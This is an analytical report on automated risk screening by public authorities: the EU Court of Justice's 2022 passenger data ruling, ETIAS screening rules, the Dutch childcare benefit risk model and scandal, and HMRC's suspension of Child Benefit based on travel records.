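The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, and the constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive behind it was valid. On 21 June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It described the surveillance as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" and accepted it only for terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.

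The judges used the Commission's figures to estimate that at least five out of six flags were wrong. That estimate fits the figures for 2018 but is slightly too high for 2019, and it counts every discarded flag as an error. The judges still found that false positives and missed cases did not make the system unsuitable, partly because it had already identified some dangerous passengers. They added that its suitability "essentially depends" on human review working properly. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called it regrettable that the judges had not struck down the directive.

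The Court also ruled out self-learning systems for the preset criteria. The directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined", so a unit may not use machine learning that can change the criteria, their weights or the assessment process without human intervention or review.

The judges were also concerned that such systems could make human review pointless. If nobody can understand why a program produced a hit, the reviewer has no reasoning to check, and the passenger may be unable to prove to a court that the result was discriminatory.

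The ruling's implications are less clear for a model that learns from past cases and then stays fixed. If officials approve a short decision tree, like the one Canada uses for visitor visas, its criteria are pre-determined and a reviewer can read them. A large neural network could also stay fixed, but its opacity would raise the same problem for reviewers and courts. The Court's reasoning therefore seems to count against opaque models in general, although the ban itself covers systems that change without human control.

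Under the judgment, each country must have clear and precise rules that guide and support reviewers, so that they work consistently and do not discriminate. Each unit must give its reviewers objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in a relevant crime. If the review does not produce a reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the hit on. The unit must document all its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer's result.

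These requirements go well beyond what the Commission checked in 2020, when it found that every country had written the duty to review hits into law and that units had technical designs and procedures to enforce it. These findings were evidence that review took place, but not that reviewers had good reasons for confirming hits.

Reviewers will find it especially hard to check, as the Court requires, that the automated processing does not discriminate, even indirectly. A reviewer who sees one file cannot tell whether a rule flags one ethnic group more often than another. That would require comparing hits across groups, but the directive forbids units to process data that reveals ethnic origin. Data protection officers and national regulators can at least examine the rules. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the Court insisted they have access to the content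 of the criteria.

Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, though they need not be allowed to see the criteria. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. But people can only challenge a check they know about, and in 2,549 of the German cases in 2025, the alert called for observation or a covert check.

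### Germany after the ruling

Germany changed its practice without first amending its law. It now selects flights within the EU by risk assessment, because the Court ruled out blanket screening of these flights unless a country faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. It also deletes most records after six months instead of keeping them for five years. In 2025 it deleted about 585.5 million records after six months and kept about 399,000 in a form that hides the passenger's identity.

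The deletion is a substantial change, but the selection of flights still seems broad. By the end of 2025, Germany was screening every incoming route from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones. It processed 631,768 flights within the EU that year, 17% more than in 2024. The Court allows a country to screen all such flights for a limited period if the threat is serious enough and a court or independent body can review the decision. The German government cited a risk assessment in its answer but did not describe the threat behind it.

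It is even harder to tell whether review itself has improved. The government says that staff check every hit, but it did not describe the criteria they use or say how many hits from preset criteria survived review, although these hits worried the Court most. Germany had not yet introduced preset criteria in 2019, according to a government answer in the Bundestag, the federal parliament. By October 2025 it had 83 active sets of criteria, which it calls patterns, and the oldest had been running since December 2021. Patterns produced only 4,615 of the 247,042 cases in 2025, or under 2%. The overall removal rate of 59% is therefore almost no help in judging how reviewers handle these cases, since it would hardly change whether they confirmed all of them or none.

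Better data may reduce false matches more than stricter review would. New EU regulations will require airlines to send passport data collected at boarding through a central router, which should allow the authorities to check booking records against that data. The router was still in development in June 2026.

### ETIAS and its screening rules

People who can visit most of Europe without a visa, including British and American citizens, will have to apply online for an ETIAS authorisation before a short visit. Kosmo's *ETIAS* gives the fee as €20 and says the authorisation will last up to three years, or until the passport expires.

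The EU adopted the ETIAS regulation in September 2018 and planned to launch the system in 2021. After several delays it set the launch for the last quarter of 2026, but in August it postponed it indefinitely. Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributes the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the new biometric register of border crossings. UNIAN (2026) reports in *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* that by 19 October the Commission had still not named a date or given an official reason. Rowland (2026) writes in *ETIAS* that a launch in 2026 is now unlikely. Applying will be voluntary for the first six months after launch.

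Under the 2018 regulation, software will compare each application with European and Interpol databases, a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime, and a set of screening rules. If it finds no match, it will issue the authorisation without an official seeing the application. Like Canada's visa software, it will be able to approve applications but not refuse them.

If there is a hit, the application goes to a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. Staff there have 12 hours to check whether the applicant's details really match. If they do not, the system issues the authorisation. If they do, or if doubts remain, the file goes to a national unit, usually in the country whose data caused the hit. If only the screening rules caused the hit, the file goes to the country the applicant plans to visit first. The national unit can ask for documents or, exceptionally, an interview.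 It normally has to decide within 96 hours of the application, but has longer if it needs more information.

The national unit must refuse an applicant who is under an SIS alert barring entry, so the only useful human check is whether the applicant is the person in the alert. Otherwise, the unit must assess the risk individually, and the regulation forbids it to refuse anyone automatically because of a screening rule.

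A refusal must state its grounds and explain how to appeal. Applicants appeal in the country that refused them, under its national law, which may be difficult from abroad. They can also apply again, since an earlier refusal does not automatically lead to another.

The screening rules are a form of profiling. The Commission defines risks to security or public health and risks of illegal immigration, and the central unit turns these into indicators that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A hypothetical indicator could describe men under 30 from a certain city who have no occupation. The central unit's check offers such applicants little protection, because it only confirms that they fit the description. The national unit judges whether a particular 25-year-old from that city is likely to overstay.

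The statistics behind the rules may include high rates of overstaying and refused authorisations in particular groups. Refusal rates could create the same feedback loop that critics saw in the British Streaming Tool. Overstay records are less prone to this, but they are only as reliable as the border register. If the register has no record of someone's departure, that person will look like an overstayer.

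In 2017, while the ETIAS regulation was under negotiation, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights warned that the rules could discriminate indirectly, because details such as residence or occupation can be closely linked to ethnic origin. The EDPS asked that year for convincing evidence that ETIAS needed profiling.

The final regulation answers these concerns only in part. It keeps the profiling but requires indicators to be targeted and proportionate. They may not be based on age or sex alone, and may not use information that reveals ethnic origin, religion and other protected characteristics. The regulation also creates a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, with members from both institutions, to assess the rules and make recommendations, but the board cannot veto a rule. An indicator that combines a city with an occupation could also comply with the wording of the ban and still mostly affect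 one ethnic group. The Court of Justice held in the passenger data case that neutrally worded criteria must not put protected groups at a particular disadvantage. That judgment interprets a different law, but an applicant who challenges an ETIAS refusal could ask a court to apply the same reasoning.

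## The Dutch tax authority's risk scores for childcare benefit

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a program called the risk classification model to choose which benefit claims its staff should examine. Staff were not told why the program had chosen a claim. In its 2022 ruling on air passengers, the Court of Justice warned that human review could become pointless under similar conditions, when nobody understands why software has flagged someone. The model played a part in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and which brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

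### Paying first and checking later

Childcare benefit refunds part of what parents spend on registered childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. The amount depends on income, which the tax authority already records. In 2005 the government made a branch of the authority responsible for paying it. This branch, Belastingdienst/Toeslagen (here the benefits office), is now called Dienst Toeslagen.

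*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a system based on trust. The tax authority had eight weeks to pay an advance, usually before it had checked anything, and later reclaimed any overpayment. This made fraud easy. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The tax authority had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, and this case increased that focus.

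The model was supposed to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts and to prevent abuse. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised the authority for confusing the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

### How the model scored a claim

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains the procedure. Every month the office's main computer system prepared draft decisions on childcare and rent benefit. Before the office paid, the model compared new claims and changes to existing ones with thousands of earlier claims that staff had found correct or incorrect. It then gave each new or changed claim a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90% of claims scored below 0.2. In principle, staff were to check every claim that scored above 0.8, then as many of the next highest as staffing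 allowed.

The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare they included the type of care, the distance between home and nursery, the number of children, existing benefit debts and whether the parent was single. One indicator recorded whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the score. The ministry justified this indicator by citing the Bulgarian fraud and staff's experience that foreigners made more mistakes on their claims. But a foreigner's right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator that took this into account.

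The tax authority said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013. The indicator counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. The regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016, because the office had not documented earlier versions of the model. The office removed the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors, and for rent benefit after April 2019.

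NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* later reported that the authority had acknowledged that low incomes had raised the score, and high incomes had lowered it, since at least March 2016. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which showed how long they had been in the country. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) conceded that this too was linked to nationality. The ministry had compared the roughly 79,000 people whom staff checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone who received the benefits, and found that the model had disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and non-citizens.

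The ministry pointed out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, which explains part of this pattern, but it could not rule out bias. Bias could have come from the way the office trained the model. It first used claims that staff had already checked, and later added claims that the model itself had selected. It also added some randomly chosen claims, which should have weakened any feedback loop but would not help if officials' decisions on the claims were unreliable. Officials could reject a claim because a document was missing, so the model may have learned to find parents who struggled with paperwork rather than parents who had no right to the money.

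### Reviewers who did not know why

The model selected claims for review and never decided them. An official examined each selected claim, but the tax authority told the regulator that this official "does not know why the system selects a case". According to the Ministerie van Financiën, officials did not know the score either.

Hiding the score should have reduced the risk of confirmation bias. But as in Canada, officials could guess how the software had rated a case from the fact that they had received it.

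Hiding the reasons is harder to defend. Suppose the model gave a claim a high score mainly because the nursery was 40 kilometres from the parent's home. An official who knew this could ask about the distance, learn that the parent worked near the nursery, and close the case. Without that information, the official had to check the whole claim against the law, which gave the parent many more chances to fail on something unrelated. Officials also could not warn the model's developers that an indicator was misleading, because they never saw which indicators had affected the score. The ministry later accepted that data specialists and reviewers needed to exchange this kind of information. The office could have kept the score hidden and shown officials the reasons after they had formed a first view.

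Officials could still see a claimant's nationality in the main computer system, and the regulator concluded that they looked at it when reviewing claims. A later government study of 2,400 files found no mention of nationality. That is some reassurance, but nationality could have influenced officials who didn't write it down.

### What happened to a family

Once the model had selected a new claim, the office held back payment, sometimes for months, until an official had finished reviewing it. Families who had asked for an increase in their existing benefit kept getting the old amount until then.

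The official could telephone the parent or the nursery, but usually wrote to ask for evidence. If the parent did not answer fully, the law required the office to send a reminder and wait until its deadline had passed before stopping the benefit. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Eerste Kamer, 2024), the 2,400-file study published by the Dutch senate, shows how rarely the office did this. The table covers 200 childcare files in which the office stopped the benefit. The model had selected half of them, and the office had selected the other half because the benefit was large.

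| | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 100 | 100 |
| Office asked for evidence by letter | 92 | 70 |
| No complete reply on file | 88 | 53 |
| Office sent a reminder | 6 | 6 |
| Parent objected or asked for a revision | 30 | 16 |
| Parent succeeded | 21 | 10 |
| Government later recognised the parent as a victim | 35 | 45 |

In most of the files the model selected, the office stopped the benefit after it wrote to the parents and did not get a complete answer. Some parents may have had nothing to send. Others replied, but the ministry has admitted that the office lost or failed to record documents and wrongly cut benefits as a result. In some procedures, the office unlawfully stopped the benefit on the same day it sent the reminder.

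Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority consistently refused to tell parents which information it considered wrong or what evidence was missing. The file study seems to contradict this, but its finding that nearly all the letters stated clearly what the parent should send was a judgement by the authority's own staff. The two findings are compatible if parents knew which papers to send but not what the authority suspected.

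The model selected nearly 93,000 claims over the years, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and officials reduced or stopped between 60% and 70% of the total. This rate probably overstates the model's precision, because it counts a missing reply as a correct flag. The success rate of the parents who objected also suggests that many of these decisions were wrong. The 93,000 claims led to only 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

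A demand for repayment often followed. Until the end of 2019, officials could stop the benefit and reclaim what they had already paid out because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Suppose a parent receives €9,600 in benefit but pays the nursery only €1,400 of her €1,500 share. The office reclaims the full €9,600 because she is €100 short. Amnesty International describes families who had to repay such debts immediately and in one sum after a missing signature or a late payment.

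Officials could also label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross negligence" and then refuse a personal payment plan. Spread over two years, the debt in the example would cost €400 a month, which some families could manage. Officials applied the label to 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare claims that the model had selected, or 12%, compared with under 1% of the rent claims. In some periods the office applied it automatically to any debt above a certain amount, whether or not there was any sign of intent. The study suggests that this explains the gap, because childcare debts were larger. Families lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke down under the strain.

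### How much of this the model caused

The model's scores determined whom officials examined, but the harshness of the examination resulted from human decisions. Parliament had passed the law, and the tax authority read it strictly. Under that reading, even an official who read every file carefully would have been expected to reclaim large sums for small faults. The courts supported this reading until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, abandoned it.

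Many parents came under suspicion without being flagged by the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to investigate organised benefit fraud. The team often targeted childcare agencies. A tip might concern false records of hours, or several parents' accounts opened from one internet address. The investigators then collected data on parents connected to the case, including their nationalities, and in two cases they requested a list of all claimants of a particular nationality. A parent could therefore become a suspect because of the agency that looked after their child, whatever their own risk score. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found the tax authority's approach disproportionately harsh, and an official advisory committee later concluded that the authority had deliberately gone beyond the limits of enforcement.

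Investigators in the group investigations sometimes looked up the model's risk scores for the parents involved. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the investigators had not used the model, and had to correct this four months later. The consultancy PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores with outside partners had not directly led the office to cut or stop benefits.

The Eerste Kamer study gives the best evidence on what share of the victims the model selected. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected for either benefit, the government had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal by January 2024. If Amnesty's "tens of thousands" of falsely accused parents means even 20,000, these 5,500 would be little more than a quarter of them, and some may have been harmed by something other than the model's selection. The study does not show how many of the other victims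 came from group investigations, so it cannot be used to compare the two routes.

The researchers also tested whether officials treated the model's cases more harshly than others, and found no sign that they did. After leaving out files chosen because the parent was a known victim, they found that 146 of 500 childcare claimants selected by the model later gained recognition as victims, compared with 145 of 500 whom the office had picked for their large benefits. However, officials marked more of the model's cases for special handling (233 out of 600, compared with 186), and this marking sent every later change by those parents to manual review as well.

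The study is limited because its comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable and the selection of large childcare benefits had used data prepared for the model. The researchers also recorded what officials had done without judging whether any decision was right. Still, the result is plausible, because the same strict rules applied to everyone officials checked.

However, it does not rule out discrimination by the model. As with Canada's visa model, a group whose cases the software sends to officials more often will also receive wrong decisions more often, even if the officials treat everyone alike.

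### Findings, fines and compensation

In July 2017, the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select parents for checks. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits office admitted that the first answer was wrong and the second incomplete.

The regulator's 2020 report found three violations. The office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need, and still held them for 110,000 people in January 2020. It had also used citizenship in the model and nationality in its search for organised fraud. The regulator found both uses discriminatory as well as unlawful. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. The responsible minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, called it "very painful" and did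 not contest the fine, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *NL* (2021).

A second fine, of €3.7 million, was for a blacklist called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), in which the tax authority recorded people it suspected of tax or benefit fraud. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that 270,000 people were on it. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) divides the fine among six violations, including €1 million for having no legal basis and €750,000 for incorrect and outdated entries. The authority had shut down the list in February 2020. In its reply, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that the tax authority needed fundamental improvements.

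The model does not seem to have been a major route onto the blacklist. Within a year of a review, the benefits office had blacklisted 28 of the 1,200 sampled people whom the model had selected and 34 of the 1,200 whom it had not.

Amnesty International judged that the citizenship indicator amounted to racial profiling. It also found that the authority had a financial incentive, because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Amnesty called for bans on using nationality in risk scores of this kind and on using self-learning programs in government decisions with legal effects. The second ban is broader than the evidence from this case requires. The citizenship indicator would also have been discriminatory in a fixed rule, and the program's developers could read its weights even though reviewers could not. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to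 the model.

Two parliamentary reports spread the blame beyond the tax authority. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), from December 2020, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised lawmakers and judges. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), from February 2024, dealt more directly with the model, finding that it lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

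In its 2021 letter, the ministry acknowledged that the model had most often selected vulnerable people, and that the office had examined the model's technical performance without asking often enough what it was for. The government offered recognised victims a fixed payment of €30,000. Amnesty objected that a fixed sum did not account for individual circumstances or provide redress for discrimination. By December 2024 the government had still not decided whether to compensate people solely because the model had selected them.

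### The authority's other systems since 2020

The benefits office officially ended the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law. The office had already stopped running it in November 2019, when it needed the reviewers for a backlog of objections and complaints. It now promises that an official will assess every claim a model selects. Officials already did this with the old model, so the promise would not have prevented the scandal. Two less prominent changes probably matter more. The office no longer stops a benefit on the day it sends a reminder, and it has deleted special-handling marks more than a year old.

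The benefits office has also used an algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a large amount, so that a personal adviser can help them report changes in time. Over 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm. The Dutch Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. If a parent tells an adviser about a mistake, an investigator might therefore use it as evidence. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

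The data protection regulator put the tax authority under special supervision in 2024. The supervision will last five years and covers the authority's risk models, according to Security.NL's *AP-onderzoek naar logging en monitoring bij Belastingdienst niet openbaar*. Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, reports that the regulator will let the authority use sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases, to check for discrimination. This permission follows a fine for misusing nationality, and it eases an obstacle that Europe's air passenger units still face when they try to compare how their rules affect different groups.

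People are still trying to learn whether they were on a blacklist. In September 2026 the Council of State ordered the finance minister to decide again on a request from two of them, because he had not searched a sealed data vault and other restricted parts of the authority's systems (Raad van State, *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek*, 2026).

A court accepted the authority's account of human review in another case that year. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Rechtbank* (2026) describes a small accounting firm that had claimed a VAT refund. A program called OB Negatief, which applies preset rules to about 2.6 million such returns a year, selected the claim. The authority then audited five years of accounts and demanded over €64,000. The firm argued that the decision was fully automated. The authority replied that the program only chose returns for a closer look, and that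 an official decided whether to investigate and whether to correct anything. The court saw no reason to doubt this, since the firm had offered no concrete facts against it. Taxpayers, like visa applicants in Canada, would rarely have such facts.

The data protection regulator was better placed to ask for them. In November 2026 the government sent parliament the regulator's report on the tax authority's record from 2024 to mid-2026, 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). According to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the tax authority failed ten of the twelve checks. It could not show that people were meaningfully involved where it used algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. It also lacked adequate records of which employees had viewed which data.

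The regulator's finding means that the authority could not back up, across its systems, the kind of assurance the court had accepted seven months earlier. It does not prove that officials rubber-stamp the software's choices, or that the court was wrong about OB Negatief. A spokesperson said that putting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years. The authority said it was dissatisfied with the results and would look for improvements it could make sooner.

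## The British tax authority's use of border records to stop Child Benefit

Like its Dutch counterpart, the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays a benefit to families with children and may end it when a parent does not answer a letter. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because airline records suggested that they had moved abroad. About 14,400 of them were in fact entitled to it. In a smaller trial in 2024, experienced staff had checked payroll records before HMRC suspended any payments. Those staff were not available for the expansion, so HMRC suspended payments first and checked payroll records at the end of the process.

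In 2026–27, Child Benefit is worth £27.05 a week for the eldest child and £17.90 for each other child. Almost seven million families receive it, and claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom. The National Audit Office audits government spending for Parliament. Its report *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC, the tax authority, may have no contact with a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to people who had left the country. It estimated total fraud and error in Child Benefit at £270 million in 2024–25.

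### Missing return journeys

HMRC and the Home Office began discussing the use of travel data in 2021. Under their arrangement, HMRC sends the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office matches these against its passenger records and, by a fixed rule, returns the details of anyone who seems to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

Most of the records come from information that carriers must supply before departure, so they show who intended to travel, including people who cancelled or missed the flight. The United Kingdom does not collect border control data when people leave, and the systems the Home Office uses for data sharing hold no such data on arrivals. The pilot and the first rollout used only flight records, so a parent who flew to Paris and came home by ferry would appear to have stayed in France. The EU's planned travel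 authorisation system has the opposite risk, because records of departure may be missing.

*Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child*, published by the Northern Irish news site The Detail, describes the case of Sharna Vincent. She had booked a family trip to Portugal in October 2023 but fell seriously ill and spent eight weeks in hospital. Two years later HMRC wrote that she had left the country and that it was stopping her Child Benefit. She phoned to explain that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, but says the staff were not interested. HMRC could probably have settled the matter by checking her payroll record before it sent the letter.

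The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. HMRC accepted this and designed the pilot accordingly.

### The pilot of 2024

The Digital Economy Act, which allowed HMRC and the Home Office to share the data, requires a pilot before any wider use. HMRC ran one from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Simple checks removed 79 of these, for example because the claimant had died or no longer received the benefit.

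Experienced compliance staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax, for signs that the claimant had worked in the United Kingdom during or after the apparent absence. Staff had to judge how strong this evidence was, because the system also records occupational pensions, which people can draw abroad, and someone on the payroll of an international company may work in another country. A company director's payroll record is also weaker evidence of residence. The check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches. HMRC never opened an enquiry into them, and their payments continued.

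HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and wrote to ask for evidence that they lived in the country. It ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply. By the auditors' count, HMRC found 61% of these claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments. HMRC regarded the 61% as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately. The other 39%, or 1,411 claimants, were eligible but lost their payments for a time.

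HMRC at first believed the pilot was more accurate than this. Dan Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, gave the original results in a parliamentary answer, *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025): 933 eligible claimants, a non-compliance rate of nearly three quarters and £17 million saved. Neither the minister nor the auditors explain why the number of eligible claimants later rose by 478. Presumably some proved their case after HMRC first rejected it.

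### Moving the check to the end

For the rollout, HMRC planned to use staff experienced in compliance work on tax credits, a benefit that closed in April 2025. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for temporary staff to do at the start of an enquiry and moved it to the end, but still suspended payments at the start. A parent with a steady job in the UK would therefore have her payments stopped and have to prove where she lived before anyone checked the wage records HMRC already held.

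Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" the check, but the removal of this safeguard was deliberate. The National Audit Office found that operations, analysis and policy staff had decided at a workshop in May 2025 to move the check. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, also described the move as a decision in *Oral evidence* (2026) to the Treasury Committee, the House of Commons committee that oversees HMRC. He said that staff had wanted to streamline the process and wrongly judged that the change would make no material difference.

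At the same workshop, HMRC lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU and three neighbouring countries. Some people who move there can keep the benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC had found in the pilot that it needed more information to identify them. It therefore replaced a six-page letter with a 14-page one containing over 70 questions, and sent it to every EEA traveller, whatever their nationality. HMRC believes EEA travellers were most of the claimants but cannot say how many there were. It had not tested the form or consulted its customer service specialists. The standard evidence for an enquiry included travel tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a summary from the family doctor. One father said in The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*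 that his son had not been ill and had no recent appointments to show.

HMRC also did not notice until the rollout had begun that the Home Office was searching five years of travel data instead of the 12 months it had used in the pilot. HMRC said it missed the change because about the same proportion of claimants matched, which is surprising, since a longer period should contain more absences. Older absences are also weaker evidence that someone lives abroad now. Some letters concerned children born after the parent's supposed departure.

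HMRC opened 268 enquiries in the week of 8 September and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Weekly calls from claimants rose from 141 to 2,798 over the same period. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, although complaints about Child Benefit as a whole had not increased. At the end of October it stopped opening new enquiries, allowed people to confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and trained the temporary staff to carry out a simpler payroll check. By mid-November HMRC had used this check to restore 5,327 people's payments.

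The tax authority made this correction quickly, which weakens the argument that its staff could not have checked payroll records at the start. The simpler check was less rigorous and tended to favour the claimant, but that fault is tolerable because the check is meant to avoid suspending eligible people's payments.

### How many eligible claimants lost payments

The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the rollout by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed. The figures are from April 2026.

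| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible by other means | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office said in its press release that "over 8000" eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This matches the 8,829 in the table but leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, whose payments HMRC had also suspended. Together the two groups make 14,156, or 59% of the total, a percentage given in a note to the press release. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) reported that about 14,400 claimants had been found eligible and 9,300 ineligible by late July, with around 100 cases still open. HMRC had by then finished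 more cases and reversed some decisions. The count that includes claimants cleared by the payroll check is the better measure of how many eligible families the scheme affected.

Moving the payroll check explains only part of the difference from the pilot. If HMRC had excluded the 5,327 people the check eventually cleared, it would have opened 18,467 enquiries and found 49% of the claimants ineligible, still well below the pilot's 61%. A check at the start might have narrowed this gap by also clearing people who telephoned before anyone looked at their payroll records. HMRC attributes the lower rate to the telephone confirmations, which required less evidence. The five-year search may also have contributed.

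A payroll check would not help everyone. Jessica Paine, a university lecturer on the Isle of Wight, lost her benefit because of a flight to Mexico that she never took. She is self-employed, so the PAYE system has no record of her work.

The travel data were least reliable in Northern Ireland, where people often use Dublin airport. Someone who flies out of Belfast but returns through Dublin and crosses the land border has no recorded return. Marks reports that HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible. The flags were therefore correct in 10% of cases there, compared with about 40% in the rest of the country.

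Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But if nine in ten of those people were also eligible, 140 cases would have been enough to show it when examined separately. The gaps in data on travel through Ireland were already documented, so HMRC did not need a pilot to discover them.

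### Why the ineligible share rose from 8% to 41%

For months, HMRC found few incorrect claims among the people the scheme flagged as having left the country, but the figure later rose sharply. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that HMRC had found only 1,019 claimants, or 4.3%, to be claiming incorrectly by the end of December. The table uses the corrected monthly totals in Marks's letter, as rounded by HMRC.

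| | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

HMRC closed about 9,500 cases in January and February and found the claimant ineligible in roughly 8,600 of them, or nine in ten. The rate was high because of which cases remained, not because HMRC had become better at detecting emigrants. By December it had already cleared people who had a payroll record or replied quickly, and most of the rest had not answered. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), a summary of an earlier letter from Marks, reports that HMRC would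 write by the end of November to everyone it had not yet contacted and give them another four weeks, so for many claimants the deadline would have expired around the end of the year.

Marks told the Treasury Committee on 13 January that 5,600 enquiries remained open because the claimants had not responded to calls or letters, and that HMRC "deemed" them to have left the country. If none of them replied later, they would make up about two thirds of the 8,600 new findings of ineligibility. The true share could be higher, because HMRC later corrected the number of open cases in December to 10,000. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC had wrongly included cases that it screened out without opening an enquiry. Stopping payments to people who did not reply probably explains most of the rise, but nobody outside HMRC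 can calculate the exact proportion, because it has not published how many of the 10,000 failed to reply and how many sent evidence that it rejected.

A parent's failure to reply is some evidence that they have left the country, because an emigrant may never see a letter sent to an old British address and a parent who still lives there has a good reason to reply when the money stops. Families with higher incomes have less reason to reply, since they have to pay back some or all of the benefit through the tax system. Other parents who do not reply may have moved house, been ill or given up on a form with over 70 questions. In the Dutch childcare files, officials often stopped the benefit after an incomplete reply, and the government later recognised many of those parents as victims. American tax audits by post also raise the question of what a missing reply shows.

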